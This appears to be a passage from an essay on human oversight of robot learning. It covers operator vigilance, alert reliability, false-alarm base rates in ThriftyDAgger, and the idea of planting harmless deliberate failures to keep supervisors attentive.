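The program may still be worth using. Suppose a robot starts to fail 20 times an hour and an operator without help misses 10 percent of the failures, or two an hour. If a program handles 19 of the 20 and the operator, now bored, misses half of the rest, the operator misses one failure every two hours instead of four. The system works better even though the operator is five times as likely to miss any given failure. It would be worse overall only if the remaining misses did more than four times as much harm on average, which is possible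 if they include the unsafe failures that the program can't handle.

A dependable alert would avoid the problem, because the operator could read or leave the room until alerted. This works well when the alert misses almost nothing and the robot can wait, which it cannot do if a part is already slipping. Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while control changes hands, and the ThriftyDAgger simulation stopped until the operator pressed a key.

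Missed alerts are the more serious weakness. In the ring task and a block-stacking task, 19 of ThriftyDAgger's 206 training attempts failed with a person available to help. When a person watched and decided when to step in, only 1 of 208 failed. Some of the 19 may have failed after the robot had called for help. The watcher was also supervising a single robot in a simulator, which people do well. It would be useful to repeat the comparison with people who have already watched for two hours. But if one attempt in ten can fail without a useful alert, and failures are expensive, a person still has to watch the robot.

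False alerts do harm more slowly. Suppose an alert catches 95 percent of failing attempts and also sounds on 5 percent of good ones. Early in training, if 90 of 300 attempts would fail, it sounds about 96 times, and 89 percent of those alerts are correct. Later, when only 3 of 300 would fail, it sounds about 18 times, and 16 percent are correct. The alert is as accurate as before, but the operator now has good reason to delay responding.

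ThriftyDAgger's budget could make this worse. The method sets its thresholds from the riskiest and least familiar 1 percent of recent situations, so it will tend to keep calling the operator at about the same rate even when the robot hardly ever fails. The operator could lower the budget as the robot improves, but the system might then miss more of the remaining failures. Some unnecessary calls may be useful because they give the operator something to respond to.

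### Planted failures

Airport security uses this idea. Some X-ray machines insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. Screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would, and their employer learns how many of the inserted images they miss.

The Yale researchers whose participants pushed a robot arm toward the right hole similarly suggested having robots make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes. The reasoning is sound, because people detect more signals when signals are common, and operators can get feedback on a planted failure because the correct answer is known. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, review evidence that telling people about their hits and false alarms helps them keep detecting signals with few false alarms, and that the improvement can last after the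 feedback stops. This evidence supports giving feedback more than it supports planting failures, and it comes from screen tasks instead of robot supervision.

Planting failures would take little robot time. If an operator sees 240 attempts an hour and one of them would fail on its own, five planted failures an hour would raise the failure rate from 1 in 240 to 1 in 40 and use about 2 percent of the attempts. The 15 planted failures in a three-hour session would also serve to measure takeover times.

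Planted failures have to be harmless if the operator misses them, so the arm should stop itself before it drops or breaks anything. They also have to look real, or people will learn to spot the fakes and relax the rest of the time. The log should record the faulty action that the arm carried out, not the one the policy proposed. Otherwise, a method like RLIF will penalise an action that was fine.

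The most likely side effect of planting faults is more unnecessary corrections. Suppose the arm wobbles in 60 percent of attempts that are going to fail and in 1 percent of good ones. With one real failure in 240 attempts, about 20 percent of attempts with a wobble fail. If a dropped part is twice as bad as an unnecessary correction, the operator should step in only when the chance of failure is above 33 percent, so here the operator should wait. With five planted failures added, about 61 percent of attempts with a wobble fail, so the operator should step in. But in attempts without a planted fault, the chance of failure after a wobble is still 20 percent, so about four out of five of those takeovers interrupt a robot that would have succeeded.
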